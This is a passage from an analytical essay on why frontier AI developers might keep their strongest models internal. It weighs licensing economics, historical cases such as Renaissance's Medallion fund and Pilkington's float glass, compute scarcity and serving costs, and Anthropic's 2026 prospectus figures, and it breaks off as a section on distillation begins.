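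The newsletter itself called the scenario unlikely. Withholding would probably destroy the developers' API revenue shortly before they hoped to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also rejected the idea in an interview that week. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and called concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing".

Altman had taken the same position earlier in the year. Rediff's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns* reported in February that he considered it "disastrously bad" for one company or country to hold all the power of AI, even in the name of safety. In *Our principles*, OpenAI likewise promises to resist consolidation of power and to give everyone access to AI. A company that has said this repeatedly would hurt its reputation somewhat by reversing itself.

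Still, these statements are compatible with keeping a very strong model internal for a while. OpenAI could give everyone access to AI without giving them its best model, or give them that model later than its own researchers. It could also sell narrow products built on a model, keep the model itself internal, and argue that it had put AI in everyone's hands. By late November OpenAI had still not released the model behind its mathematics manuscripts. This doesn't show that Altman was insincere, since the company may have had safety reasons or unfinished work.

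### Why selling usually makes sense

Customers know things about their own work that an AI developer doesn't. A hospital knows how its staff hand over patients at the end of a shift, and an insurer knows which of its claims are likely to be fraudulent. A developer could learn some of this, but it would have to hire people, get licences and build a sales force in every field. It could run all of its customers' businesses, just as a shopping centre's owner could run all of the centre's shops. The owner usually doesn't, because the tenants are better at it and the owner can charge them rent.

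Some uses lose value as more people adopt them. Suppose a model finds a 1% price difference between two exchanges on which traders could move $100 million a year. One trader could make $1 million from it. When a second trader learns of it, competition narrows the difference, perhaps to 0.5%, and the two share $500,000. A developer that finds something like this should use it and tell nobody. Most customers of a language model aren't in this position; a hospital, for example, can write better discharge notes without making another hospital's notes worse.

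A developer can't enter every market, so it gives up a lot of revenue if it refuses to sell to anyone. Suppose ten industries would each pay 30 for access. The developer has no products in nine of them, but in the tenth, selling access would reduce the profits from its own products by 45. Selling to all ten brings a net 255 and refusing all ten brings nothing, while the best policy, selling only to the nine, brings 270. Rent dissipation is therefore mainly a reason to refuse particular customers. It justifies keeping a model entirely internal only if the developer's own products cover most of what customers would do with the model, or if the developer can't tell which customers would hurt its profits. The second condition is plausible for an API, because a customer that says it is building an accounting tool can use the same access to build something else.

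This is consistent with Fosfuri's finding that firms license less when they have a larger market share. BP, for example, licensed its acetic acid process selectively because it had a large share of that market, but licensed its polyethylene process aggressively because its share there was small. As AI developers sell more products of their own, they will have more to lose from supplying competitors, so they should have more reason to be selective, as BP was with acetic acid.

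Customers can anticipate a developer's move into their markets, which Big Technology describes as a long-standing threat to software companies. A customer that fears this may spread its work over several models, avoid sending the developer valuable data, or pay for an open-weight model that nobody can take away. Each of these reduces the developer's revenue even while it still sells its best model. Withholding that model would strengthen the fear, because customers would be building on weaker technology than the developer used to compete against them. Big Technology gives no figures on how many customers have acted on this fear, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

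The way a company divides its work can also lead it to sell too little. Arora, Fosfuri and Roende, in *Managing Licensing in a Market for Technology*, modelled a firm in which the business unit that uses a technology also decides whether to license it. The unit knows most about possible deals, but the firm rewards it mainly for product sales, so it passes up licences that would profit the firm as a whole. An AI developer with separate teams for its coding product and its API could have the same problem. If the product team had the final say, it might well keep a model off the API even when selling access would earn the company more. Arora and colleagues expect central management to take over these decisions as the market for a technology grows.

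### Holding a better model in reserve

A developer might also withhold a model to discourage new competitors. Suppose a new company would have to spend $10 billion training a frontier model before earning anything. It expects to earn $15 billion if the market leader keeps selling its current model, but only $4 billion if the leader responds with a better one. If the leader already has the better model and can release it the day the newcomer launches, the newcomer expects to lose $6 billion and stays out. Investors who foresee that loss may also refuse to fund the company.

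The threat is fairly credible, because once the newcomer has launched, the leader has a strong incentive to release its best model. But a reserve can deter only people who know about it, so the leader has to reveal enough about the model to frighten investors. It also needs enough spare compute to serve the model at short notice. And a reserve loses value every month as other developers improve, so the leader has to keep replacing it.

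The larger problem is that the leader could release the better model now. A newcomer would face the same strong competitor and the same expected loss, and the leader would earn money from the model in the meantime. Holding it in reserve is better only if selling it early has some drawback. Early release might help rivals improve their models, or the new model might mostly replace sales of the leader's existing, profitable one. Uncertainty could also favor holding it back, since a newcomer would have to guess how good a model it must beat.

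There is no good public evidence that an AI developer has held back a better model as a deterrent. OpenAI did publish mathematics and perplexity scores from models that customers couldn't use, which a deterrence strategy would roughly require, but a company might also do this to attract researchers, impress investors or share interesting mathematics. Deterrence is a poor explanation for OpenAI's earlier long lags, because a model can deter only people who know about it, and OpenAI kept o1 secret for most of its development.

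The clearest evidence that a developer wanted to deter competitors is an email about releasing a model. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted the email, which Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022 and which became public in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. Altman proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the AI company Stability or anyone else did. He thought such releases discouraged others from publishing similar models and made it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The reserve argument rests on the same reasoning, that investors won't pay to build something that will face a strong competitor. But Altman wanted to release the competing model, and the one he had in mind was far from OpenAI's best.

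Whatever the leading developers have held back, they still have competitors. Big Technology counted five to seven developers at or near the frontier by July 2026, more than the one or two people had once expected. It pointed to Chinese open-weight developers and to Google, Meta and SpaceX, which it described as insensitive to profit. Deterrence works by making entry unprofitable, so it has little effect on a company that is prepared to lose money.

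## What have firms in other industries done with their best technology?

Companies in finance, retail, glassmaking and computer hardware have also had to decide whether to keep a technology to themselves or sell it. Renaissance Technologies and Amazon stopped providing something that outsiders had been paying for. Bitmain used its bitcoin-mining machines and also sold them, and Google did the same with its AI chips. Pilkington, a British glassmaker, licensed its best process to all its main competitors.

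### Renaissance's Medallion fund

Renaissance is a hedge fund firm on Long Island that trades stocks, bonds and commodities by algorithm. Its Medallion fund opened in 1988, and Institutional Investor reported that it had returned 34.2% a year by the time it closed to outsiders. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) calculated that $10,000 left in the fund for its full 29-year history would have become about $100 million.

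Jim Simons, who ran the firm, stopped accepting new money from Medallion's clients in 1993. In 2005 he decided to remove outsiders, and from 2006 only employees, former employees and their families could invest. Fortune (2024) reported that Simons believed the algorithms would stop working if the fund got too large, so he paid out the profits every year to keep the fund at around $10 billion.

Size matters because a fund that buys a lot of something pushes the price up while it is still buying. Suppose the first dollars earn 100% a year and the return drops by 5 percentage points for every billion dollars invested. With $K$ billion, the yearly profit in billions is

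$$K(1 - 0.05K),$$

which is highest at $K = 10$. A $10 billion fund earns 50%, or $5 billion. A $15 billion fund earns only 25%, or $3.75 billion, so the last $5 billion made everyone poorer.

Once the Medallion fund is at its best size, an outsider's dollar can only replace an employee's. Medallion's very high fees eventually reached 5% of assets and 44% of profits. At a 50% return, those fees would bring in about 27 cents on an outsider's dollar, while an employee's dollar earns the full 50 cents for the firm and its staff. Renaissance needed outsiders' money until its own people were rich enough to fill the fund, but from then on it had good reason to exclude outsiders.

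Renaissance's secrecy protected its Medallion fund from other traders, who could have made the same trades without paying the firm. That secrecy doesn't explain why Renaissance closed the fund to outside investors. Investors don't normally see a fund's algorithms, so removing the outsiders did little to protect the method.

Renaissance continued to sell weaker funds to outside investors. In 2020 these lost more than 10%, while Medallion, its internal fund, gained 76%.

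### Amazon and the Kiva robots

Kiva Systems made robots that carry shelves of goods to warehouse workers. It sold the robots widely. D'Andrea (2014) lists Gap, Staples, Walgreens and Toys "R" Us among Kiva's customers, and mentions a system of 1,000 robots at one American retailer.

Amazon bought Kiva, a maker of warehouse robots, for $775 million in 2012. Kiva said it would keep selling to other retailers, but it soon became clear that Amazon was taking everything Kiva made (Tobe, 2016, *The technology gap left by Amazon's acquisition of Kiva Systems*). When their contracts ran out, the other retailers found no equivalent on the market. A handful of start-ups took four years to fill the gap, according to Transport Topics' *How Amazon Triggered a Warehouse Robot Arms Race*.

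When Amazon bought Kiva, the robots stayed the same and only their owner changed. An independent Kiva lost nothing when a retailer's warehouses became more efficient, but Amazon competed with those retailers. In Arora and Fosfuri's terms, a pure research laboratory had become part of a manufacturer. Amazon also had enough warehouses to use a great many robots itself, and because the robots had no close substitute, refusing to sell them denied its competitors almost the whole benefit.

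Ten years after buying Kiva, Amazon had more than 520,000 of the robots. That is good evidence that they were worth using, but weaker evidence that Amazon gained by keeping them to itself. It could have run the same number while selling others, unless Kiva couldn't make enough for everybody.

Amazon stopped selling Kiva's warehouse robots to other companies and eventually lost control of the field. Kiva's former customers still wanted robots, which gave new companies a ready market. TechTarget's *How Amazon launched the warehouse robotics industry* describes a wave of start-ups that formed in response. By refusing to sell, Amazon probably shortened its lead.

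### Bitmain's mining machines

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to add the next block of transactions to the currency's shared record, and the winner receives newly issued coins. The network issues coins at about the same rate however many machines compete, so a miner's expected income is proportional to its share of the network's computing power. Bitmain sold mining machines and also ran its own. Each machine it sold reduced what its own machines earned, so it had a reason to keep the best ones.

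Bitmain mostly sold its mining machines rather than keeping them for its own use. CoinDesk's *Bitmain By the Numbers* (2018), using figures from the prospectus for the company's planned Hong Kong share listing, shows that hardware sales rose from 79% of revenue in 2015 to 94% in the first half of 2018, while the share from Bitmain's own mining and other businesses shrank. Ledger Insights concluded from the same prospectus that mining wasn't a major source of Bitmain's profits, although many people had assumed it was.

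Selling mining machines could be profitable for Bitmain even though it reduces the company's own mining income. Suppose the network has 100 units of computing power, 5 of them Bitmain's, and pays out $1,000 a day. Bitmain earns $50. If it sells machines that add 20 units, its share falls from 5% to about 4.2%, and it loses about $8 a day. The buyers earn about $167 a day, nearly all of it at the expense of other miners, and Bitmain can collect much of that through the price of the machines.

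Bitmain could instead run the 20 units itself and raise its income by $158 a day. Before costs, keeping the machines and selling them are worth about the same. The choice depends on who has cheap electricity and somewhere to put the machines, and on who is willing to bet on the price of bitcoin. Bitmain had 11 mining farms in China, according to Euromoney, but a buyer who pays in advance takes over the risk that the price will fall.

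Bitmain's hardware revenue reached $2 billion in the second half of 2017, but in 2018 it had too many machines in stock and had to cut prices. Bitcoin Magazine reported that it wrote down its inventory by $391 million and that its gross margin fell from 54% in 2016 to 36% in the first half of 2018. Any machines Bitmain had kept for its own mining would have lost value too, so selling machines instead of keeping them limited its losses.

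Bitmain wouldn't have gained much by keeping its mining hardware to itself either. It had 74.5% of the market in 2017, so if it had stopped selling, miners could have bought from its competitors.

### Google's chips

Google designed its tensor processing units, or TPUs, as chips for training and running AI models. For most of their history, Google used them mainly for its own work, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory*. Outsiders could rent them through Google's cloud business but couldn't buy them. Google then began promoting them heavily to outside customers as a cheaper and more power-efficient alternative to Nvidia's chips.

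Anthropic, one of the largest of these customers, develops models that compete with Google's. In October 2025 Google agreed to let Anthropic use up to a million TPUs, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic signs deal with Google Cloud to expand TPU chip capacity* put at more than a gigawatt of capacity by 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by February 2026 Google wanted to sell chips for customers to install in their own data centres, and believed it could take up to 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue within a few years.

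Google seems to have given up little by supplying a competitor. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon and Nvidia, so a refusal would have raised Anthropic's costs or slowed it down for a while, but would hardly have stopped it. The money would have gone to another chip supplier. Google keeps plenty of TPUs for itself, although its researchers can't use the ones it supplies to Anthropic.

Google is still selective about who gets its TPUs. The Information quotes its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on delivering them to a "select group of customers", particularly in financial services and frontier AI. Google's talks with several smaller cloud companies about hosting the chips mostly ended without a deal. For the Anthropic deployments, Google made a deal with one newcomer, Fluidstack, and guaranteed billions of dollars in leases and debt. Google's policy went from internal use, to rental, to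 sale to chosen customers, and each step required more than lifting a restriction.

### Why Pilkington licensed float glass

High-quality flat glass used to be expensive because manufacturers had to grind and polish both sides, which removed about a fifth of the original glass. Alastair Pilkington, an engineer at the glassmaker Pilkington but unrelated to its owners, worked out how to float a ribbon of molten glass on a bath of molten tin so that it came out smooth. The company announced the process in January 1959 and kept it exclusive for about three years, selling its own float glass before licensing the process to a competitor, the Pittsburgh Plate Glass Company, in 1962.

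Pilkington says it made this decision to earn income and to make sure that other companies wouldn't find it worthwhile to develop their own technology. *A Combinatorial Model of Organizational Innovation* (Grandori and Prencipe, 2004) adds a third reason, which is that Pilkington was a relatively small company without the money or managers to build plants around the world. By the 1990s a typical plant cost $100 million to $150 million. At that price, the 55 that opened worldwide between 1984 and 1991 would have cost $5.5 billion to $8.3 billion.

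A lack of money to expand abroad probably mattered more to Pilkington's decision to license the process than the cost of inventing it. Bricknell (2007), in *Innovation Investment*, doubts the popular story that the invention nearly ruined the company. Pilkington originally approved £225,000 for the first full-scale plant, in a year when its profits were £6 million, though the total cost was far higher in the end.

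The licences were restrictive. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Pilkington plc and Pilkington Holdings Inc* (1994) sets out the terms of more than 60 agreements, which covered over 90% of the world's flat glass production. Licensees paid lump sums and royalties and had to hand over their own improvements for a period. Most could build plants only in their home territory. Pilkington reserved some markets for itself and turned down applicants that didn't already make flat glass. The government alleged that Pilkington kept enforcing the restrictions after its main patents had expired. Pilkington denied acting unlawfully and settled, so no court tested the claims, but there is little doubt about the basic terms of the licences.

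These terms gave Pilkington much of what it might have hoped to gain by keeping the technology to itself. Competitors paid for the technology, had less reason to invent a substitute, and mostly stayed out of each other's markets. According to Time, Pilkington expected in the late 1960s that float glass would eventually bring in about $240 million a year from fees, royalties and exports. Royalties later helped pay for plants and acquisitions abroad.

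The licences also slowed improvement for a time. Ogami (2015), in *The False S-curve Shaped by Licensing Agreements*, studied the range of glass thicknesses that float plants could make. Progress was fast at first, while licensees competed. It stalled as the patents neared expiry, because companies didn't want to hand over improvements they could soon keep to themselves. Progress picked up again after they expired.

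Pilkington's *Invention of Float Glass* acknowledges that some people think the company threw away a monopoly by licensing float glass. It might have earned more by refusing licences, but it would have had to build plants much faster than it could afford. Competitors would also have had a strong reason to find another way of floating glass, and others did eventually develop their own float processes.

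### Which conditions favoured keeping?

Four conditions seem to explain most of the difference between these firms. Keeping a technology in-house is more attractive when its returns shrink as others use it, when the owner can exploit it fully alone, when competitors can't learn how it works or get an equivalent, and when the owner has enough capital.

| Technology | Do returns shrink as others use it? | Can the owner exploit it alone? | Can competitors be kept from an equivalent? | Does the owner have enough capital? | What the owner did |
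|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medallion's algorithms | Yes, sharply | Yes | Yes, for decades | Yes, after the early years | Excluded outsiders |
| Kiva's robots, under Amazon | Yes, where the users compete with Amazon | Largely, in its own warehouses | For about four years | Yes | Ended outside sales |
| Bitmain's machines | Yes | Only with more sites and electricity | No | Partly | Sold most, mined with some |
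| Google's TPUs | Somewhat, where the users compete with Google | No | No, Nvidia and others sell chips | Yes | Used them, rented them, then began selling them |
| Float glass | Yes, within each market | No | Probably not for long | No | Licensed competitors, with restrictions |

Only Renaissance's Medallion fund clearly meets all four conditions, and Renaissance is the only one of these firms that excluded outsiders for good commercial reasons that have lasted. Bitmain's case shows that shrinking returns alone don't make a firm keep its technology to itself. Google sold its chips even though it had the capital to keep them. Five well-known cases can't establish a rule, and they probably understate how often firms keep their best technology, because the business press doesn't report on processes that companies successfully hide.

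Frontier models meet the second condition least well. Renaissance's algorithms had only one use, which about 300 people at the firm could fully exploit. A language model has thousands of uses, far more than its developer could pursue alone. In this respect it is more like float glass, which Pilkington could have kept to itself only by building a plant in every country that wanted windows. The exception is the developer's own research, a large use that needs no outsiders, as Amazon's warehouses were for Kiva's robots.

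Models meet the first condition only for a few uses, such as trading and AI research, where a tool is worth less once a competitor has it too.

A developer may be able to keep a model's weights as secret as Renaissance kept its algorithms, but competitors can train a comparable model without them. Retailers waited four years for a substitute for Kiva's robots, while AI developers' leads over each other seem to have lasted months, so the developers' position is closer to Pilkington's.

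Capital is also a problem for developers that depend on customers and investors. Renaissance paid out its profits because its fund had no use for more money. Anthropic, by contrast, got some of its chips through a deal in which a competitor guaranteed the leases. Google is better placed because it can draw on money from its other businesses.

AI models differ from these technologies in two further ways, one that favors selling access and one that favors keeping the model internal. Pilkington had to teach its competitors how to make float glass, and they kept that knowledge permanently. Selling API access gives away much less. But a strong model can also help its developer build the next one. Kiva's robots didn't design better robots, and Renaissance couldn't make Medallion much more profitable by reinvesting its profits. If a model's contribution to research compounds, keeping it could be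 worth more than keeping any of these technologies was, but their history doesn't show how much more.

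## How does scarce computing power affect which models are sold?

A developer's researchers and its customers need the same chips. When chips are scarce, selling the largest model means selling less of a smaller one or doing less research. A developer may therefore keep a model internal even if it has no wish to hide it, because the chips are worth more to it for other uses.

### What it costs to serve a large model

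A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the computation per token is about

$$C \approx 2N$$

operations, where $N$ counts only the active parameters, the ones the model uses for that token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so a token takes about 74 billion operations. Kimi K2, from July 2025, is bigger, at about a trillion parameters, but uses 32 billion and needs slightly less arithmetic. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish these numbers for their leading models. (The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the earlier ones, which becomes a large cost in long conversations.)

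Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a model, because the chip has to fetch each parameter from memory before using it, and fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. A chip roughly like Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations and read about 3 trillion bytes a second. If it runs a model with 50 billion parameters, all active and each taking up one byte, the arithmetic would allow 10,000 tokens a second. But the chip must read all 50 billion bytes to produce each token for a single customer, so it can produce only 60 tokens a second, which leaves more than 99% of its computing power idle.

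Developers get around this by batching. The chip fetches each parameter once and applies it to many customers' conversations together, so serving a hundred customers takes little more time than serving one. Memory limits the batch size, because the chip also keeps a separate working record of each conversation, which customers can't share. If the record takes 100,000 bytes per token, a conversation of 1,000 tokens needs 0.1 gigabytes and one of 100,000 tokens needs 10 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and the model fills 50, so only three of the long conversations fit.

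With a chip that rents for $3 an hour, this gives:

| Conversations at once | Length of each | Tokens per second for each customer | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 tokens | 60 | 60 | $14 |
| 100 | 1,000 tokens | 50 | 5,000 | $0.17 |
| 3 | 100,000 tokens | 37 | 112 | $7.40 |

Real systems spread a model over many chips, which leaves more room for conversations, and they have overheads that this sketch leaves out. But the cost for the big batch is not far from what DeepSeek reported in early 2025. Each of its servers, with eight Nvidia H800 chips, produced about 14,800 output tokens a second. That is 6.7 million tokens per chip-hour, or about 30 cents per million tokens at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

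A model with ten times as many active parameters needs ten times the arithmetic and must read ten times as much data from memory, so its tokens cost very roughly ten times as much. Its inactive parameters must also be held in memory. A very large model may therefore need dozens of closely connected chips to run at all, which is why Nesov thought the number of new Nvidia server racks would limit how widely OpenAI could offer one.

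Reasoning further multiplies the computing power needed for each answer. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer produces 41 times as many tokens as one that answers directly. Its conversations are also longer, so fewer fit in a batch.

Customers' need for speed also limits batch size, because each customer's output slows down as the batch grows. A programmer waiting for a reply will notice the delay, but nobody is waiting for a research job that runs overnight. A developer can therefore run its own overnight jobs in large, slow batches and pay less per token than it would to serve customers who expect quick replies. If only a few people use the model internally, the batches may be too small for this to work. Either way, giving a very large model to a few thousand staff should take far fewer chips than offering it to everybody.

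### When is a large model worth selling?

Suppose an hour on one chip can produce 10 million tokens of a mid-sized model, which sell for $15 per million, or 2 million tokens of the developer's largest model, which sell for $50 per million. The hour earns $150 with the mid-sized model and only $100 with the largest. To match the mid-sized model, the largest would have to sell for

$$\frac{150}{2} = 75$$

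dollars per million tokens. At $50 the developer would still make a large profit on each token, since the chip costs only a few dollars an hour to rent. But it would earn $50 an hour less than it could have. What the same chips would have earned or produced in their best other use is the opportunity cost of compute.

But customers may accept $75, because they mostly care what a finished task costs. If the largest model completes a task with a fifth of the tokens, the task costs the customer the same and uses the same amount of chip time.

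Research is a third use for the hour. Its value is hard to know, but it presumably declines as researchers work through their best ideas. Say the first hour of research is worth $300 to the developer and each further hour is worth $2.50 less, and that customers at $15 would fill 40 hours with the mid-sized model. The developer should then divide its hours like this:

| Use | With 100 chip-hours | With 150 chip-hours |
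|---|---|---|
| Research | 60 | 80 |
| Selling the mid-sized model | 40 | 40 |
| Selling the largest model | 0 | 30 |

With 100 hours, the last hour of research is worth $150, the same as an hour of selling the mid-sized model. The largest model would earn too little per hour to be worth selling, but staff can still use it during their 60 hours. To outsiders, the developer would appear to be hoarding its best model while customers offer to pay well for it.

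With 150 hours, the developer runs out of customers for the mid-sized model. It does more research until another hour of research is worth only $100, and uses the remaining hours to sell the largest model. The developer now sells this model because it has more chips, not because the model or its price has changed.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, provides the best figures on how a developer makes this choice. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

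| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | Filed |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | Filed |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | Filed |
| Free access | At most 0.12 | At most 0.64 | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least 1.20 | At least 5.93 | Tom's Hardware's estimate |

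Paying customers therefore got at most 27% of the compute, down from at most 44% a year earlier, even though revenue had grown 14-fold. The last row of the table combines very different uses, including staff using Claude for their own work and training runs for models that Anthropic later sold. It would also include running models that customers couldn't buy, but there is no separate figure for that.

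The updated filing quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) says Anthropic has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A company selling shares has a reason to tell investors this, since it implies that only supply limits sales. Anthropic also cut its prices, which is unusual for a company with more customers than it can serve. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, price reductions and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, perhaps because competitors were cutting their prices too.

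Anthropic's spending on extra chips is better evidence of a shortage. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that compute under short-term commitments costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. Anthropic still spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its total compute spending for the quarter. It was clearly short of chips, though it could have needed them for research as well as for serving models to customers.

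### Does Anthropic value research above sales?

Anthropic's finances seem to show that scarce computing power must affect which models are sold. Customers paid the company $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, about $10.7 billion (66%) was left, or roughly $4.50 for each dollar spent on serving. If Anthropic had customers waiting and still put more than twice as much compute into training, research and internal use than into serving customers, it presumably expected more than $4.50 back from each dollar it spent on those uses.

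But $4.50 is an average, and Anthropic's choice depends on what one more dollar spent on serving would earn, which could be much less. For example, some customers pay a fixed monthly subscription, so letting them use Claude more brings in nothing right away.

Average revenue per dollar of compute can overstate what an additional dollar will bring in, as Anthropic's third quarter roughly illustrates. In the second quarter, the company had $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, including both research and serving. By the third quarter, its compute spending had risen by about $4.3 billion and its revenue by $5.4 billion, so each additional dollar of compute came with only about $1.25 of additional revenue. That figure doesn't measure the return on an extra dollar of serving, because some of the new compute probably went to research and much of it was expensive.

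Anthropic bought much of this capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its spending in early 2026 reflected its 2025 forecasts. When demand then surged, revenue rose much faster than compute costs. Those forecasts explain how many chips Anthropic had, but not why, once the chips arrived, it used most of them for work other than serving customers.

Anthropic could probably have moved at least some of its chips to other uses. It manages them as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It doesn't disclose how it decides what is productive. It might compare uses week by week, in which case outsiders could learn a lot about how much it values research from how it splits the chips. Or managers might reserve a fixed share for research months in advance and leave the rest for sales.

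Anthropic probably doesn't always give paying customers priority for compute. If it did, it would be unlikely to have unmet demand while most of its compute went to other uses, unless the shortages occurred only at busy times of day or affected only a few models.

If Anthropic's statement about demand is true, the company gave up some sales to do research and training, which is evidence that it values that work highly. But training also produces the models it will sell next year, so the choice was partly between selling now and selling later. The choice therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic values research above sales in general.

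Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and reports that the company says it will lose to rivals otherwise. A company that believes this would give research a lot of chips, even at the expense of profitable sales. But an ordinary software company that was growing very fast and spending heavily on its next product might divide its chips similarly.

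### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so its figures are less useful. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main numbers from OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. These figures don't show how OpenAI divided its chips between research and customers.

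Epoch AI, working largely from press reports, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with around $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving models. It thought most of the research compute went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models.

That would put OpenAI's serving share at a little under 30%, close to Anthropic's in 2026. The match could easily be a coincidence, since one number is an estimate and the companies were at different stages of growth.

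### Models too expensive to offer widely

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model so far, is the clearest case of cost deciding what customers could buy. Altman called it giant and expensive and said the company was out of chips, so at first only subscribers to the $200-a-month plan got it in ChatGPT. Through the API it cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, cost $2.50 and $10. In April, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API in July, saying that a new model, GPT-4.1, did as well or better on many tasks at much lower cost and with less delay.

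OpenAI evidently didn't find GPT-4.5 worth serving to API customers, even at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Too few customers may have been willing to pay that much, and low demand also makes a large model more expensive to run because the batches are smaller. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted to keep GPT-4.5 for itself, and ChatGPT subscribers still had it after OpenAI announced its removal from the API.

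Altman was more direct in August 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-5, when he told reporters that OpenAI had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them. He didn't name the models, and he had a reason to stress the shortage because he was also explaining why the company wanted to spend enormous sums on data centres. Still, the claim is believable. A month earlier OpenAI had announced its olympiad model, which could reason for hours about a single problem and must have been expensive to run. But that model was experimental, so more chips might not have been enough to turn it into a product.

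Claude Mythos Preview was also expensive. For Project Glasswing participants who had used up their free credits, Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. If a Mythos token took five times as much chip time, Anthropic would have earned the same per chip-hour from either model. Outsiders can't tell from the price how much chip time a token took, because Anthropic also had to consider what customers would pay. Anthropic gave safety as its reason for restricting access, though some outsiders suspected a lack of compute. A developer that is only short of chips can generally raise the price until demand matches supply, instead of turning buyers away.

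### Falling costs and new chips

Strong models have become cheaper since then. Anthropic says that in September Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. It attributes both cuts to lower prices and better efficiency, and says it preserved its margins. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again promoting cost and speed, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

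Whether this leads a developer to sell its largest model depends on what gets cheaper. In the earlier example, suppose engineers double the largest model's output to 4 million tokens an hour. At $50 per million it now earns $200 an hour, more than the mid-sized model's $150, so it is worth selling. If they double the mid-sized model's output too, that model earns $300 an hour and the largest still has to fetch $75. (It would help a little that customers for the mid-sized model then fill only half as many hours.)

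Competition can have the same effect as better engineering. If rivals force the price of the mid-sized model down from $15 to $8, an hour of selling it earns only $80, and the largest model, at $50, becomes the better one to sell. Cheap open-weight models could therefore lead developers to sell their strongest models sooner. They could also lead developers to move chips from serving into research, since serving would earn less.

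Anthropic's October filing left its total commitments blank. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) lists two press figures that count different things, at least $518 billion from Reuters and up to $807 billion from MarketWatch. Anthropic then filed totals of about $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, substantially all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of about $39 billion a year. One contract, with SpaceXAI, should cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is almost as much as it spent each month on all its compute in the third quarter, although it may already have been using some of the contract's capacity then.

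Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity even if the capacity goes unused, including at least $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Using a chip that would otherwise sit idle has no opportunity cost, so almost any sale is worth making. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. If so, the company could go from turning customers away to looking for them, and a lack of chips would be hard to justify as a reason to keep a sellable model internal.

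However, the shortage may last longer than these figures suggest. Anthropic expected to use more short-term compute in the near term. It also warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of its compute, compete with it and could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). And researchers can probably find a use for spare chips long after customers have bought all they want.

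Developers also have good reason not to buy enough chips to meet the highest demand they might see. Amodei has said that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it misjudged growth by a single year, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports. A cautious developer will run short whenever demand exceeds its forecast, so shortages could recur even as the total number of chips grows.

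If cost is the only reason a model is kept internal, customers should eventually get its abilities, but not necessarily from the same model. By the time chips are plentiful, the developer may have a newer model that does the same work with fewer of them, so releasing the old one would be wasteful. GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4.5 in OpenAI's API in much this way. A developer could keep a large model internal at first because it is too expensive to sell, and later because a smaller model has made it obsolete.

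## Why train a large model and sell a smaller one made from it?

A developer can make money from a model that is too expensive to serve by using it as the teacher for a cheaper student model. This is own distillation, in which one company makes both models. Customers pay to use the student, which has some of the teacher's ability.

### How a student learns from its teacher

A developer can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token, on text the teacher generates, or on the teacher's grades for the student's own outputs. It can also use all three on the same student.

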